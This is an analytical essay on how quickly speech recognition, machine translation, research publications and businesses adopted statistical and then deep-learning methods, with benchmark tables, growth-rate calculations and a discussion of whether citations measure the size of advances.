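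After 1987 the change was quick. Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, had built a recogniser called Sphinx on hidden Markov models by 1988, so the university that had entered the rule-based program was already switching methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a long series of tests for DARPA. The tasks progressed from questions about naval ships to newspaper articles read aloud, and then to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Each time error rates became low, the organisers moved on to a harder task, so the results form a separate falling curve for each task and no single trend from 1988 onwards. Rule-based programs had also largely disappeared from the tests, so nobody could measure the gap between the two methods any longer.

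Telephone conversations have the longest useful record. An IBM system had a word error rate of 43% on them in 1995, and its successor won a NIST evaluation in 2004 with 15.2%. The recordings were not the same, but taken at face value the error fell by about 11% a year:

ln(43 / 15.2) / 9 = 1.040 / 9 ≈ 0.116.

Progress then slowed almost to a halt for the rest of the decade.

### Deep networks in speech recognition

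*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported the result that persuaded many speech researchers. A deep network tested on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, lowered the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of a third. The system kept the hidden Markov model, and the network replaced only the mixture of 40 bell curves that had described the sounds each of the model's states tends to produce.

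Microsoft's researchers also built the system up in stages, which makes it possible to see where the gain came from.

| System, trained on 309 hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Older statistical model | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| Same, with neighbouring moments of sound as input | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of parameters | 19.6% |
| Better matching of sounds to states | 18.6% |
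| Small weights removed | 18.5% |

A one-layer network of the kind researchers had tried for decades did worse than the statistical model. Spreading the same number of parameters over seven layers cut the error rate by 6.1 percentage points, more than all the other steps combined.

How large a jump this was depends on the comparison. With the same 309 hours of training speech, and at the yearly rate of 1995 to 2004, the gain was worth

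ln(27.4 / 18.5) / 0.116 = 0.393 / 0.116 ≈ 3.4 years.

But a statistical system that trained on 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker and went over each recording several times had an error rate of 18.6% on the same test. The network was barely more accurate than that system, but it used less than a sixth of the data and a much simpler procedure. AI Impacts' years-of-progress method compares a new record with the previous one, so by that method the most important result in the field's move to deep learning was not a discontinuity.

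The gain also varied a lot between tasks. By 2012, research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had pooled their comparisons of deep networks with strong statistical systems.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Statistical system | Deep network | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
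| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Google's statistical system for voice input had trained on far more speech than the network, so that comparison understates the gain. On the news task, the network was compared with an unusually strong statistical system that IBM had refined over many years. Someone who knew only the Switchboard results would have expected errors to fall by a third, but would have expected very little improvement from the news result alone. The networks won on every task, which probably mattered more than the size of the gain to researchers deciding whether to switch.

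On the second Switchboard test, IBM reached an error rate of 8.0% in 2015. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports 5.8% from a combination of several kinds of network. Between 2011 and 2016 the error rate fell by about 18% a year, compared with 11% a year between 1995 and 2004.

On these figures, deep learning ended a stall and made up some of the progress missed during it, but left the error rate above the older trend. If the error rate had kept falling by 11% a year after 2004, it would have been about 3.8% in 2016, lower than Microsoft's 5.8%. The comparison is rough because the 1995 and 2004 systems were tested on different recordings. Still, whether deep learning looks like a change of rate depends on the baseline, since the years after 2011 look very fast next to the years just before them and much less so next to the 1990s.

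The title of Microsoft's paper refers to professional transcribers, whose error rate on the same recordings was 5.9%. On calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to follow, their error rate was 11.3% and the system's was 11.0%. Differences this small are about the size of the disagreements between careful transcribers. Even when the error rates are equal, programs sometimes make mistakes that no person would.

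### Candide against Systran

In translation, DARPA tested the old and new methods side by side. Starting in 1992, IBM's statistical program, by then called Candide, competed with Systran, a commercial rule-based program that some considered the best in the world. The statistical approach had met resistance. Jelinek quotes a reviewer who wrote "The crude force of computers is not science" when rejecting the IBM group's first paper for a 1988 conference.

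The organisers struggled to find a fair test. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes the first attempt, which was meant to make systems for different languages comparable. Professionals translated Wall Street Journal articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the programs translated them back into English, and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the content. The test failed because, when readers misunderstood an article, nobody could tell whether the program or the professional was at fault. Panels of expert translators also marked the output, but they were hard to recruit and rarely agreed.

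The organisers then settled on two simpler measures, defined in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994). For fluency, English speakers who saw only the output judged whether each sentence read like good English. For adequacy, they compared the output with a professional translation divided into short fragments, and judged how much of each fragment's meaning the output contained. They used a scale from 1 to 5, which the organisers converted to a score between 0 and 1. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) lists the results for French to English.

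| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran (rules) | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide (statistics) | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Candide's lead | +0.045 | +0.040 | −0.111 | −0.073 |

Candide scored higher than Systran on fluency in both years but lower on adequacy, because it lost more of the meaning. Its fluency fits how it worked, since it had learned from a very large amount of English which words tend to follow one another. Human translators scored about 0.84 on both measures, well ahead of either program.

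Systran gained 0.074 in fluency and 0.057 in adequacy between the 1992 and 1993 tests. At that pace, Candide was about half a year ahead of Systran on fluency in 1993 and 1.3 years behind on adequacy, compared with almost two years behind on adequacy in 1992. These estimates are crude because the pace comes from a single year and the judgements were noisy. When White and colleagues first tried the two measures on the 1992 translations, they had nine judges and only six scores for each system, and those scores varied widely.

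A larger test in January 1994 went worse for Candide. Thirty judges rated translations of 20 French texts, half about finance and half general news. The commercial program XLT beat Candide on all three measures that White and colleagues report: fluency (0.554 to 0.524), adequacy (0.786 to 0.638) and comprehension (0.851 to 0.781). Systran came last on comprehension with 0.684. Candide scored lower on fluency and adequacy than in 1993, even though its designers had kept working on it, so the change of texts and judges probably affected the scores as much as the year of research did.

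XLT's win doesn't show that rules were the better method. The same evaluation included Pangloss, a new research system that used linguistic knowledge to translate from Spanish. Pangloss scored 0.176 for fluency, while SpanAm, which the Pan American Health Organization used daily, scored 0.520. The new rule-based system lost to the established one by a much wider margin than Candide lost to XLT. Years of use and correction seem to have mattered more than the choice of method. Comparing a new method with a mature product usually makes the new method look worse than it is.

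By then, Candide was only partly statistical. According to Berger and colleagues, it first rewrote French verbs as infinitives with a marker for tense, reordered words to make the two languages more similar, and translated names and numbers by rule. It had learned its word translations from 2.2 million pairs of sentences, using 3,600 hours of processor time. Although Candide was behind on adequacy, it saved translators considerable time. Those who corrected its output in a special editor needed 62.5% of the time they took unaided and produced text of about the same quality.

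Statistical translation took about another decade to clearly outperform other approaches. During that time, researchers built systems that translated whole phrases instead of single words, and far more translated text became available. In NIST's 2005 tests, Google's statistical system came first for both Arabic and Chinese, far ahead of Systran. In 2009, Jelinek called the statistical approach "clearly dominant" in both speech and translation.

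### BLEU and the arrival of neural translation

NIST scored its 2005 tests with BLEU, which a group at IBM had introduced in 2002 so that researchers could test a change without hiring judges. It looks at all the sequences of one, two, three and four words in a program's output and finds the share of each length that also occur in a human translation. A word counts only as often as the human translator used it, so a program can't score well by printing "the" over and over. If those four shares are p₁ to p₄, then

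BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The factor B penalises output that is shorter than the human translation. If the output has c words and the human translation has r words, B equals 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

BLEU scores a translation by how closely its wording matches a reference translation, so a correct translation in different words scores badly. This tends to favour statistical systems over rule-based ones, since the builders of statistical systems often tuned them to raise BLEU. This bias may explain part of Google's lead over Systran in 2005. BLEU is more reliable for tracking similar systems over time, and by 2014 it was the usual way to report progress.

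In the yearly WMT contest, where people rank the entries, neural systems almost entirely replaced statistical ones between 2014 and 2017. Statistical systems still won in 2014, and the neural network that Sutskever and colleagues built that year fell short of the best of them. The only purely neural system entered in 2015 was competitive but not better overall. Neural systems won for almost all language pairs in 2016, and almost all the entries were neural in 2017.

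The University of Edinburgh entered every year and scored its English-to-German systems on one fixed set of news articles. Its best statistical system went from 20.3 BLEU in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015, or 0.85 points a year. Its neural system of 2016 scored 24.7, which gives a jump of

(24.7 − 22.0) / 0.85 − 1 ≈ 2.2 years.

Edinburgh's best statistical system of 2016 scored 22.1, so the older approach had almost stopped improving. The neural system was a little over four years ahead of it, at the average rate statistical systems had improved since 2013.

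Human ratings showed a bigger change than BLEU scores did. Wu and colleagues at Google asked people who knew both languages to rate translations of isolated, fairly simple sentences from 0 to 6. For English to French, Google's existing statistical system averaged 4.93, its new neural system 5.30, and human translators 5.50. The neural system therefore closed 64% of the gap between the old system and human translators. Across six translation directions, that figure ranged from 58% for English to Chinese to 87% for English to Spanish.

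The same team also compared BLEU with human ratings on the WMT test from English to French.

| System | BLEU | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical system of 2014 | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Google's networks | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Same, after further training to raise BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

Google's move to neural networks added 3.35 BLEU points, or 9%, and closed 62% of the gap in human ratings between machine and human translation. Google then trained the networks to score well on BLEU itself, which added 0.81 points but no improvement that the judges noticed. A one-point gain in BLEU therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in quality as people judge it.

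Translation kept improving at the faster pace. Less than a year after Google's best English-to-German result of 2016, the transformer beat it by about two BLEU points. That was more than twice Edinburgh's earlier yearly gain, though it was measured on a different set of articles.

### The four changes compared

The next table combines these results. The last column shows the time from the new method's first clear success on a shared test until it had clearly won.

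| Change | Jump at first success | Rate of progress afterwards | Years to a clear win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, rules to statistics | Unknown; narrow win in 1987 | No earlier trend to compare | 1 (1987–1988) |
| Translation, rules to statistics | 0.6 years ahead on fluency, 1.9 behind on adequacy (1992) | Faster than Systran on adequacy, about equal on fluency, for one year only | About 13 (1992–2005) |
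| Speech, statistics to deep learning | 3.4 years with equal data, none against the best system (2011) | 18% a year, compared with 11% in 1995–2004 | About 1 (2011–2012) |
| Translation, statistics to deep learning | Below the best system in 2014; 2.2 years ahead in 2016 | About 2 BLEU points a year, compared with 0.85 | 2 (2014–2016) |

These accounts don't contain enough information to measure the size of the jump in speech recognition in the 1980s. Even with the contest scores, calculating a yearly rate of improvement would require a series of earlier results on the same task, which doesn't exist. The 1992 translation figures are based on one year of Systran's progress, so they indicate little more than which program was ahead.

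None of the measurable jumps comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts calls substantial. In three of the four cases, the new method did not beat the best existing system outright at its first success. It won on one measure, won with less data, or came close with a barely explored design. Anyone who judged these methods only by whether they set a record would have noticed the change about two years late for neural translation and more than a decade late for statistical translation.

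The two transitions differ most in translation, where the first took about 13 years and the second took two. Shared tests can't explain this alone, since DARPA was already testing translation in 1992. Candide also started with far less than its successors. It had slow computers and one main source of parallel text, and it competed with products that had been corrected for years. Neural translation in 2014 could use the data, test sets and scoring methods that statistical researchers had built up over two decades. This explanation only partly fits speech. The first transition in speech took one year counting from the 1987 contest, but more than ten counting from Dragon in the mid-1970s, when there was no shared test to compare the competing approaches.

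By 2026 these benchmarks are mostly of historical interest. Large neural networks transcribe clear speech in widely spoken languages with few errors, and the main remaining difficulties are noisy rooms, overlapping voices and languages with few recordings. In the 2024 WMT translation contest, general-purpose language models were among the top systems for most language pairs.

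## How fast research papers and citations moved to the new methods

Publications give more direct evidence of when researchers switched to a new method than benchmark scores do, because researchers may switch before or after the new method begins to beat the old one. Publications also cover work that was never entered in a contest. However, papers aren't labeled "symbolic", "statistical" or "deep", so the measured date of a shift depends partly on how someone classifies them.

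### Three ways to date a takeover

The most direct way to measure how fast a field adopted a new method is to read each year's papers and calculate the share that use it. The yearly shares show how long the method took to reach a majority. But a field in transition produces many papers that mix old and new methods, and whoever does the counting has to put each one in one group or the other. For example, Candide, IBM's statistical translator, used rules to reorder words, and the deep network that impressed speech researchers in 2011 worked inside a hidden Markov model.

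Tracking vocabulary takes less work, because a program can search thousands of papers for words associated with a method. But researchers may name a method only to criticise it, and the same word can mean different things. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) reports that 2008 abstracts from ICASSP, a conference on speech and signal processing, often contained "networks" alongside "analysis" and "approach". By 2016 the phrase "neural network" had become more frequent. A search for "networks" alone could have dated the change too early.

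Following authors means listing the researchers who were active before a change and checking what they published afterwards. Unlike a count of papers, this can show whether people changed methods or newcomers replaced them. But people drop out of the record when they move to a company or another conference, and those who drop out may not be typical.

Every approach also depends on what the archive contains. The ACL Anthology is an online archive of papers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. The share of its papers with speech-related words in the title is usually below 10%, but it reached 20% in 1989. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) traces that peak to a single DARPA workshop with 79 papers. The share rose because the archive included that workshop, not because computational linguists had suddenly turned to speech.

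Growth in the number of papers on a method can also be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the method's share of research grew. The AI Index (2021) reported that the number of deep learning papers in a large online archive had grown almost sixfold in five years. If the number of all computing papers had grown by the same factor, deep learning's share would not have changed.

### From rules to statistics in computational linguistics

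The best-known attempt to date the first transition is *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008), which looked for trends between 1978 and 2006 in some 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology. It used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. The model ignores word order and treats each paper as a mixture of topics. The researchers ran it with 100 topics and kept the 36 that seemed relevant. They added ten more by choosing starting words themselves, then ran the model again and gave the topics names such as "Probabilistic Models".

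To follow a topic over time, they averaged its share across each year's papers. If C papers appeared in year y, and p(z | d) is the proportion of paper d that the program assigns to topic z, then

p(z | y) = (1/C) × Σ p(z | d), summed over the papers d of year y.

A topic model can date the start of a change, but it can't show when most papers had adopted the new method, because it measures a topic's share of the text rather than the share of papers that use the method. Suppose a year has three papers, and the topic model assigns 60%, 30% and 0% of their words to the topic of probabilistic models. The topic's share that year is 30%, although two of the three papers use such models. No single topic in the researchers' charts takes up much more than a fifth of a year's text.

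Probabilistic models began to rise in computational linguistics around 1988. Hall and colleagues looked at the ten papers from that year that scored highest on this topic or the related topic of classification. One was the IBM group's first paper on statistical translation. Six of the ten either dealt with speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition, which had adopted statistical methods earlier. Speech researchers seem to have brought the methods into the rest of the field. Only one of the ten appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Five appeared at COLING, a rival conference that may have been more open to new ideas.

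For translation, the researchers compared a "statistical" topic with a "classical" one over time and found that the statistical topic had displaced the classical one. They call this a paradigm shift that people in the field already knew about from experience. The result is less clear than the topic labels make it look. The ten most frequent words in the classical topic include "japanese", "japan" and "dictionary", so its decline may partly reflect fewer papers from Japan. The most frequent words in the topic for probabilistic models include "data", "number" and "method", which could become more common in any field that starts running experiments.

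Paper titles give a later date for the shift in machine translation. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) shows the phrase "statistical machine translation" becoming more common in titles in the early 2000s, more than a decade after IBM's first paper on the method, and then declining as "neural machine translation" rose. Authors probably name a method in the title when it helps distinguish their paper from others, so titles may miss the first few papers and the period when everyone uses the method.

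Bob Moore and IBM's Frederick Jelinek also independently counted papers by hand at the ACL meetings. Church (2009) charts their results as the percentage of statistical papers at each meeting between 1985 and 2005, and both series rise sharply. This matches Church and Liberman's recollection that such papers went from rare in 1990 to nearly universal a decade later. The two surveys support each other, but both cover only ACL, which published just one of the ten leading papers of 1988, so they probably date the start of the change somewhat late.

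Kenneth Church, who took part in the takeover, recalls in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that he and his allies had wanted only "a seat at the table". In 1993 they started a small workshop on large collections of text, which grew into a major conference and gradually became much like the ACL meeting. He thinks the field was receptive because it was short of money. Funding for AI had collapsed in the late 1980s, and statistical methods seemed likely to give modest but reliable results on simpler tasks, such as labeling each word's part of speech. The transition may therefore have been fast partly because the old methods were poorly funded, as well as because the new methods were strong.

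A fourth estimate gives a much later date. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles to Identify and Evaluate Algorithm Entities* (Wang and Zhang, 2020) searched 4,641 ACL papers from 1979 to 2015 for the names of algorithms and counted how many papers mentioned each one. Grammars, which are explicit rules for how sentences fit together, appeared in the most papers until 1996. Statistical learning methods entered the top ten in the late 1990s but did not dominate until after 2005. In a check on 100 papers, the two people who compiled the list of names each missed about one algorithm in seven, which seems too few to explain a gap of several years. The gap is more likely due to counting mentions rather than use. A statistical paper in 2000 might still have discussed grammars, and many early statistical papers relied on simple word counts, which have no algorithm name to search for.

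### The arrival of deep learning in papers

Church expected the field to change direction roughly every twenty years, based partly on the same chart of statistical papers. In 2011 he suggested that the next decade might bring a return to rationalism, the tradition of logic and linguistic theory. Neural networks took over instead, which Church and Liberman later called an "unexpected turn".

Changes in the terms used in papers suggest that deep learning took over within a few years. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* reports that at AAAI, a general AI conference, kernel methods, a popular family of statistical techniques, had become more common by 2012, but neural networks and deep learning had replaced them by 2016. At the ACL meeting, terms for neural models were the most frequent in 2015. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*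 (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) charts deep learning's share of full-length papers at four language conferences over six years and describes a growing focus on it.

The largest study of this transition, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026), covers machine learning itself, using all 22,651 papers from NeurIPS and ICML between 2003 and 2022. These two conferences had been the field's leading ones since before the rise of deep learning. In 2013 deep learning researchers founded a third, ICLR, for their own work. Keywords from the abstracts show that the gap between the older conferences' topics and ICLR's narrowed steadily over the following decade. At least part of the narrowing came from changes at the older conferences, and not only from ICLR broadening, because the 50 topics that ICLR had emphasised most relative to NeurIPS and ICML also became more common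 there.

Like Church's workshop twenty years earlier, ICLR was a meeting that supporters of a new method set up for themselves. In both cases, the established conferences later came to resemble the new meeting, and counts from the established conferences alone would have missed some of the early papers.

### What happened to the researchers who stayed close to their past work

Bao and colleagues also followed 5,359 people who had published at least one NeurIPS or ICML paper between 2003 and 2012. For each year in which a person published again, the team compared the new papers with that person's earlier ones. They used a language model to convert titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, then scored the similarity of those lists from 0 to 100. This "persistence" score averaged about 41. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations from 0 to 100 against those of other papers from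 the same conference and year.

Their main model, in simplified form, is

impact = a + g + b₁ × persistence + b₂ × persistence × after + controls.

Here a is a constant for each researcher and g is a constant for each year. The term "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The controls include the researcher's previous impact and the number and standing of their co-authors. Because each researcher has their own constant, the model compares researchers with themselves in other years. The estimates are −0.002 for b₁ and −0.177 for b₂.

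Before 2013, staying close to one's earlier work made almost no difference to citations. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence went with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, with a range of about 0.8 to 2.8 implied by the standard error. The difference is small, and the model explains only about 3% of the variation in impact. Ten more points of persistence also went with about 0.28 more papers a year after 2013.

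The citation penalty for persistence, estimated separately for each year relative to 2012, was near zero from 2013 to 2015. It then grew unevenly to 2.8 points per ten points of persistence in 2022, the only year whose estimate was clearly different from zero on its own. Topics at the leading conferences began to change well before citations started to favor researchers who moved away from their old work.

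People who had published most in the previous year tended to stay closest to their earlier work. The researchers suggest this may be reasonable, because productive people have the most output to lose while they learn new methods. Established researchers can therefore keep an older line of work visible in paper counts after its influence has begun to fade.

The evidence for a penalty has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers report themselves.

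| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat people who left as if they had kept their earlier impact | Penalty rises from 1.8 to 1.9 points |
| Treat everyone who left as having no impact | Penalty disappears |
| Compare citations only with papers on the same topic | Penalty falls by about a fifth |
| Match 926 persistent researchers with similar, less persistent ones | Impact about 1 point lower, which could be chance; 0.84 more papers a year |

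Treating everyone who left as having no impact is an extreme assumption, since other researchers kept citing their earlier papers. But many did leave, and the number of people from the group who published in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of this fall results from the study's design, because one paper before 2013 was enough to enter the group. Only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers appear in the main estimate of impact, which requires repeated publications.

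The persistence score is also an imperfect measure of loyalty to old methods. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and carried on would count as persistent, while someone who moved from one statistical technique to another would count as adaptable. This mixing probably makes the penalty for staying with statistical learning look smaller than it was. Bao and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the papers that moved closer to deep learning were better or only more fashionable.

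### Times to majority compared

The next table combines the dates for language research and general AI. In it, the first transition starts in 1988, when probabilistic models began to rise, and the second starts in 2012, with AlexNet.

| Change | Evidence | Takeover | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic to statistical | ACL papers counted by hand | Between 1990 and 2000 | 2 to 12 |
| Symbolic to statistical | Algorithm names in ACL papers | After 2005 | More than 17 |
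| Statistical to deep | Most frequent terms at ACL | 2015 | 3 |
| Statistical to deep | Frequent terms at AAAI | By 2016 | 4 or fewer |

If the share of statistical papers rose steadily during the 1990s, it passed half in about 1995, seven years after the shift began. On that assumption, the shift to deep learning took roughly half as long. This comparison is loose because a method's name can be the most frequent term at a conference before most papers use the method. By both estimates for deep learning, papers still changed more slowly than entries in the ImageNet contest, where most teams had switched within a year.

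The hand counts also suggest that researchers adopted statistical methods before these outperformed the alternatives on every task. By 2000 almost all ACL papers were statistical, but statistical translation did not clearly beat its rivals until about 2005. Most of those papers concerned other tasks, where the advantage may have come sooner. But researchers also choose methods for the papers they can write with them, and a method with room for improvement may lead to more papers than a polished product does.

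For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers, who described a burst of easy papers after each new method, as people tried it on one task after another, followed by a slower period of looking for its flaws. One compared the early stage to a land grab. Shared software had also made switching easier. Researchers had once spent most of their time rebuilding other people's programs, but now they could download them, and the time new students needed to get started fell from six months to weeks.

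The number of people publishing at ACL venues each year rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, an average of 8% a year. At that rate, a field doubles in about nine years. If nobody left and every newcomer used the new method, half the field would be using it after nine years, even if no established researcher had switched. Growth and normal turnover could therefore account for much of the first transition. The second happened within three or four years, so it probably required many established researchers to switch, unless the field was growing much faster than its average.

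BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018, spread faster still. Other researchers could download it and adapt it to their own tasks. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology cited it in 2021. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year. These were the original transformer paper, with 27% in 2021, and GloVe, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, with 21% in 2019. The 46.7% may overstate BERT's use, because papers can cite it without using it. Citations can also understate use, since at least one paper in five cited BERT, itself a transformer, without citing the transformer paper. Dating the transformer's takeover by citations to the original paper would therefore give a date that is much too late.

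### Two camps on a citation map

Citations can also show which researchers other people discuss together. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped the 100 authors cited most in 27,656 publications that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The map links two authors if the same publications often cite both. A clustering algorithm divided it into two groups of closely linked authors, which the researchers identify with the symbolic camp and the connectionist camp (people who work on neural networks).

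The division is weaker evidence for Kuhn's picture of separate communities with their own exemplars than it appears, because the map combines publications from different periods. Papers mostly cite recent work, so authors who were prominent in the 1980s would seldom appear beside those who were prominent in the 2010s, even if the two groups did not disagree. Separate maps for each decade would show whether the camps ignored each other while both were active.

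The same researchers also tracked the ratio of cited connectionist publications to cited symbolic ones. They collected 106,278 connectionist publications by searching for terms such as "deep learning" and "perceptron", and 65,522 symbolic ones using terms such as "expert system" and "logic programming". Neither list includes the main terms of statistical learning, such as "hidden Markov model" or "support vector machine", so the data largely omit the dominant method of the years in between and make the history look as if only two approaches were competing. The ratio can show when neural networks gained on symbolic AI, but not when they overtook the methods most researchers were using by then.

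### Whether citations measure the size of an advance

These counts all measure speed. In 2018 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using citations to measure the size of advances too, as part of a long disagreement with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson wanted to know whether progress in AI is unusually lumpy, meaning that a few large advances account for more of it than in other fields. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect a larger share of its citations than in other fields.

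The test has to adjust for differences in citation rates between fields, since a typical paper in one field may receive ten times as many citations as one in another. Hanson cites a 2018 article in *Science* that divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3, and so does a paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 4. After this rescaling, most fields have nearly the same distribution of scores, which is close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

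The spread of that bell curve determines how concentrated the citations are. If its standard deviation is s, the most cited tenth of papers receives a share of

Φ(s − 1.28),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With s = 1.1, the top tenth gets 43% of all citations. With s = 1.6, it gets 62%. A lumpier field should have a noticeably larger s, and a few thousand papers would be enough to see a difference of this size. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields, but he did not run the test.

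The available figures for language research give only a hint. Nearly half of the papers in one year cited BERT, which Gururaja and colleagues consider a greater concentration on one method than ever before. Church and Liberman counted almost 14,000 citations to BERT in two years. But Hanson's test concerns the whole distribution of citations, and one or two extreme papers could appear in a field whose other papers follow the usual curve. The comparison also needs the average number of citations in the same year and matching figures from other fields. Bao and colleagues converted citations to ranks, which have the same distribution in every field, so their data can't be used for this comparison.

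Hanson himself raised a related objection, that citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The next table shows two imaginary fields with five advances each.

| Advance | Size in a smooth field | Size in a lumpy field | Citations in either field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5 | 96 | 100 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 12 |
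| Fifth | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The largest advance accounts for a third of the progress in the smooth field and more than nine tenths in the lumpy one, yet the two fields have identical citations. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way, and he wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before accepting it.

There are reasons to take the objection more seriously than he did. The *Science* article attributes the common curve partly to a tendency to cite papers that already have many citations. This tendency can turn small differences into large ones in any field, whatever the size of the advances. A paper can also include only so many references, which limits how well citations can reflect an exceptionally large advance. AI Impacts found that technological trends differ widely in how often they jump. Research fields may not behave like technological trends,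 but if they vary in a similar way, a nearly universal citation curve would suggest that citations don't capture the variation.

The transformer's gain of two BLEU points in 2017 was useful but modest, and its citations came mostly from what researchers later built with it. Citations may therefore be a better measure of how much later work depends on an advance than of how much it improved on the previous record when it appeared.

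A commenter on Hanson's post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example of the opposite case. Many small improvements led up to it, and none alone produced an explosion, but together they raised the maximum yield from nothing to about 22 kilotons of TNT. Citations spread over those improvements would have made the research look smooth, although its result was one of the largest jumps on record. So even if Hanson's test succeeded, it would measure how lumpy the research was, which may not match how suddenly its results arrived. Hanson later suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant, since a patent's value depends on what the invention can do.

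## How fast products, companies and other sciences adopted the new methods

Adoption outside AI research depends on cost, reliability and demand as well as accuracy, and it usually comes later than the benchmark results. A researcher can try a new method in the next paper, but a company that switches has to pay for computers, retrain staff, deal with the program's mistakes and have customers who want the result.

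To measure how fast a method was adopted, we first choose a population, such as the large companies in one country or the requests that one product handles. We then date the first routine use and the point at which more than half of the population uses the method. We count trials separately because including them can make adoption look much more widespread. *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) reports a survey by the Butler Cox Foundation, a research service for companies, which received 104 replies from its members. Of these respondents, 13% had an expert system in operation, 62% had one in a pilot, experiment or development, 15% were considering one and 10% had done nothing. Counting the 62% as adopters would raise the adoption rate from 13% to 75%.

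### Expert systems in business

The best-documented early case is R1, later called XCON, which checked orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from about 400 components, so most orders were one of a kind. Digital had tried to automate the checking with ordinary software and failed. McDermott (1981) describes in *The Formative Years* how he built R1 at Carnegie Mellon University. He first met Digital's managers in December 1978, and by April 1979 he had a prototype with about 250 if-then rules that could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. That autumn, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980, thirteen months after the first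 meeting.

The method itself took much longer to reach commercial use, as researchers had been building expert systems since the late 1960s. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology, and it saved Digital $25 million a year.

Estimates of how many expert systems followed vary widely. Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, listed about sixty in field tests or routine use. At about the same time, The Computer Museum told visitors in its *Expert Systems Wall* that industry was using several hundred. A year later, suppliers who answered Butler Cox's survey claimed 4,400 applications, 3,500 of them from two suppliers. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what people counted as a system. Du Pont, where even sophisticated systems could run on personal computers, told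 Time that it had 200 in use, while IBM had 50. In Britain, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, found that most large organisations had a project team, but even the most experienced companies had only 8 to 12 working applications, and some famous companies had none.

The spending figures are just as hard to compare. Butler Cox collected estimates that put 1986 spending at $400 million to $1 billion in the United States and $80 million to $160 million in Europe. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) put the income of American tool vendors at about $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989. These later figures leave out hardware, companies' own staff and the large consulting firms, so they don't show that spending had collapsed. Cutter also warned readers not to believe any specific number in the newsletter.

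Makers of specialized AI computers declined steeply. Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. *Symbolics, Inc* reports that the company's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. By then, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same kind of software, so part of this fall came from customers switching computers. Tool vendors' income rose while Symbolics shrank, and Cutter Information Corp. announced in early 1990 that the "AI winter" was over.

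Continued use is a better test of adoption. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone many of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse by 1992, and about a third were thriving. The main causes of disuse were users who never accepted the system, developers who left, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in company priorities, none of which benchmarks measure. Technical failure and poor returns did not explain most of the losses. Forecasters had expected the market to reach $4 billion, but it reached about a tenth of that.

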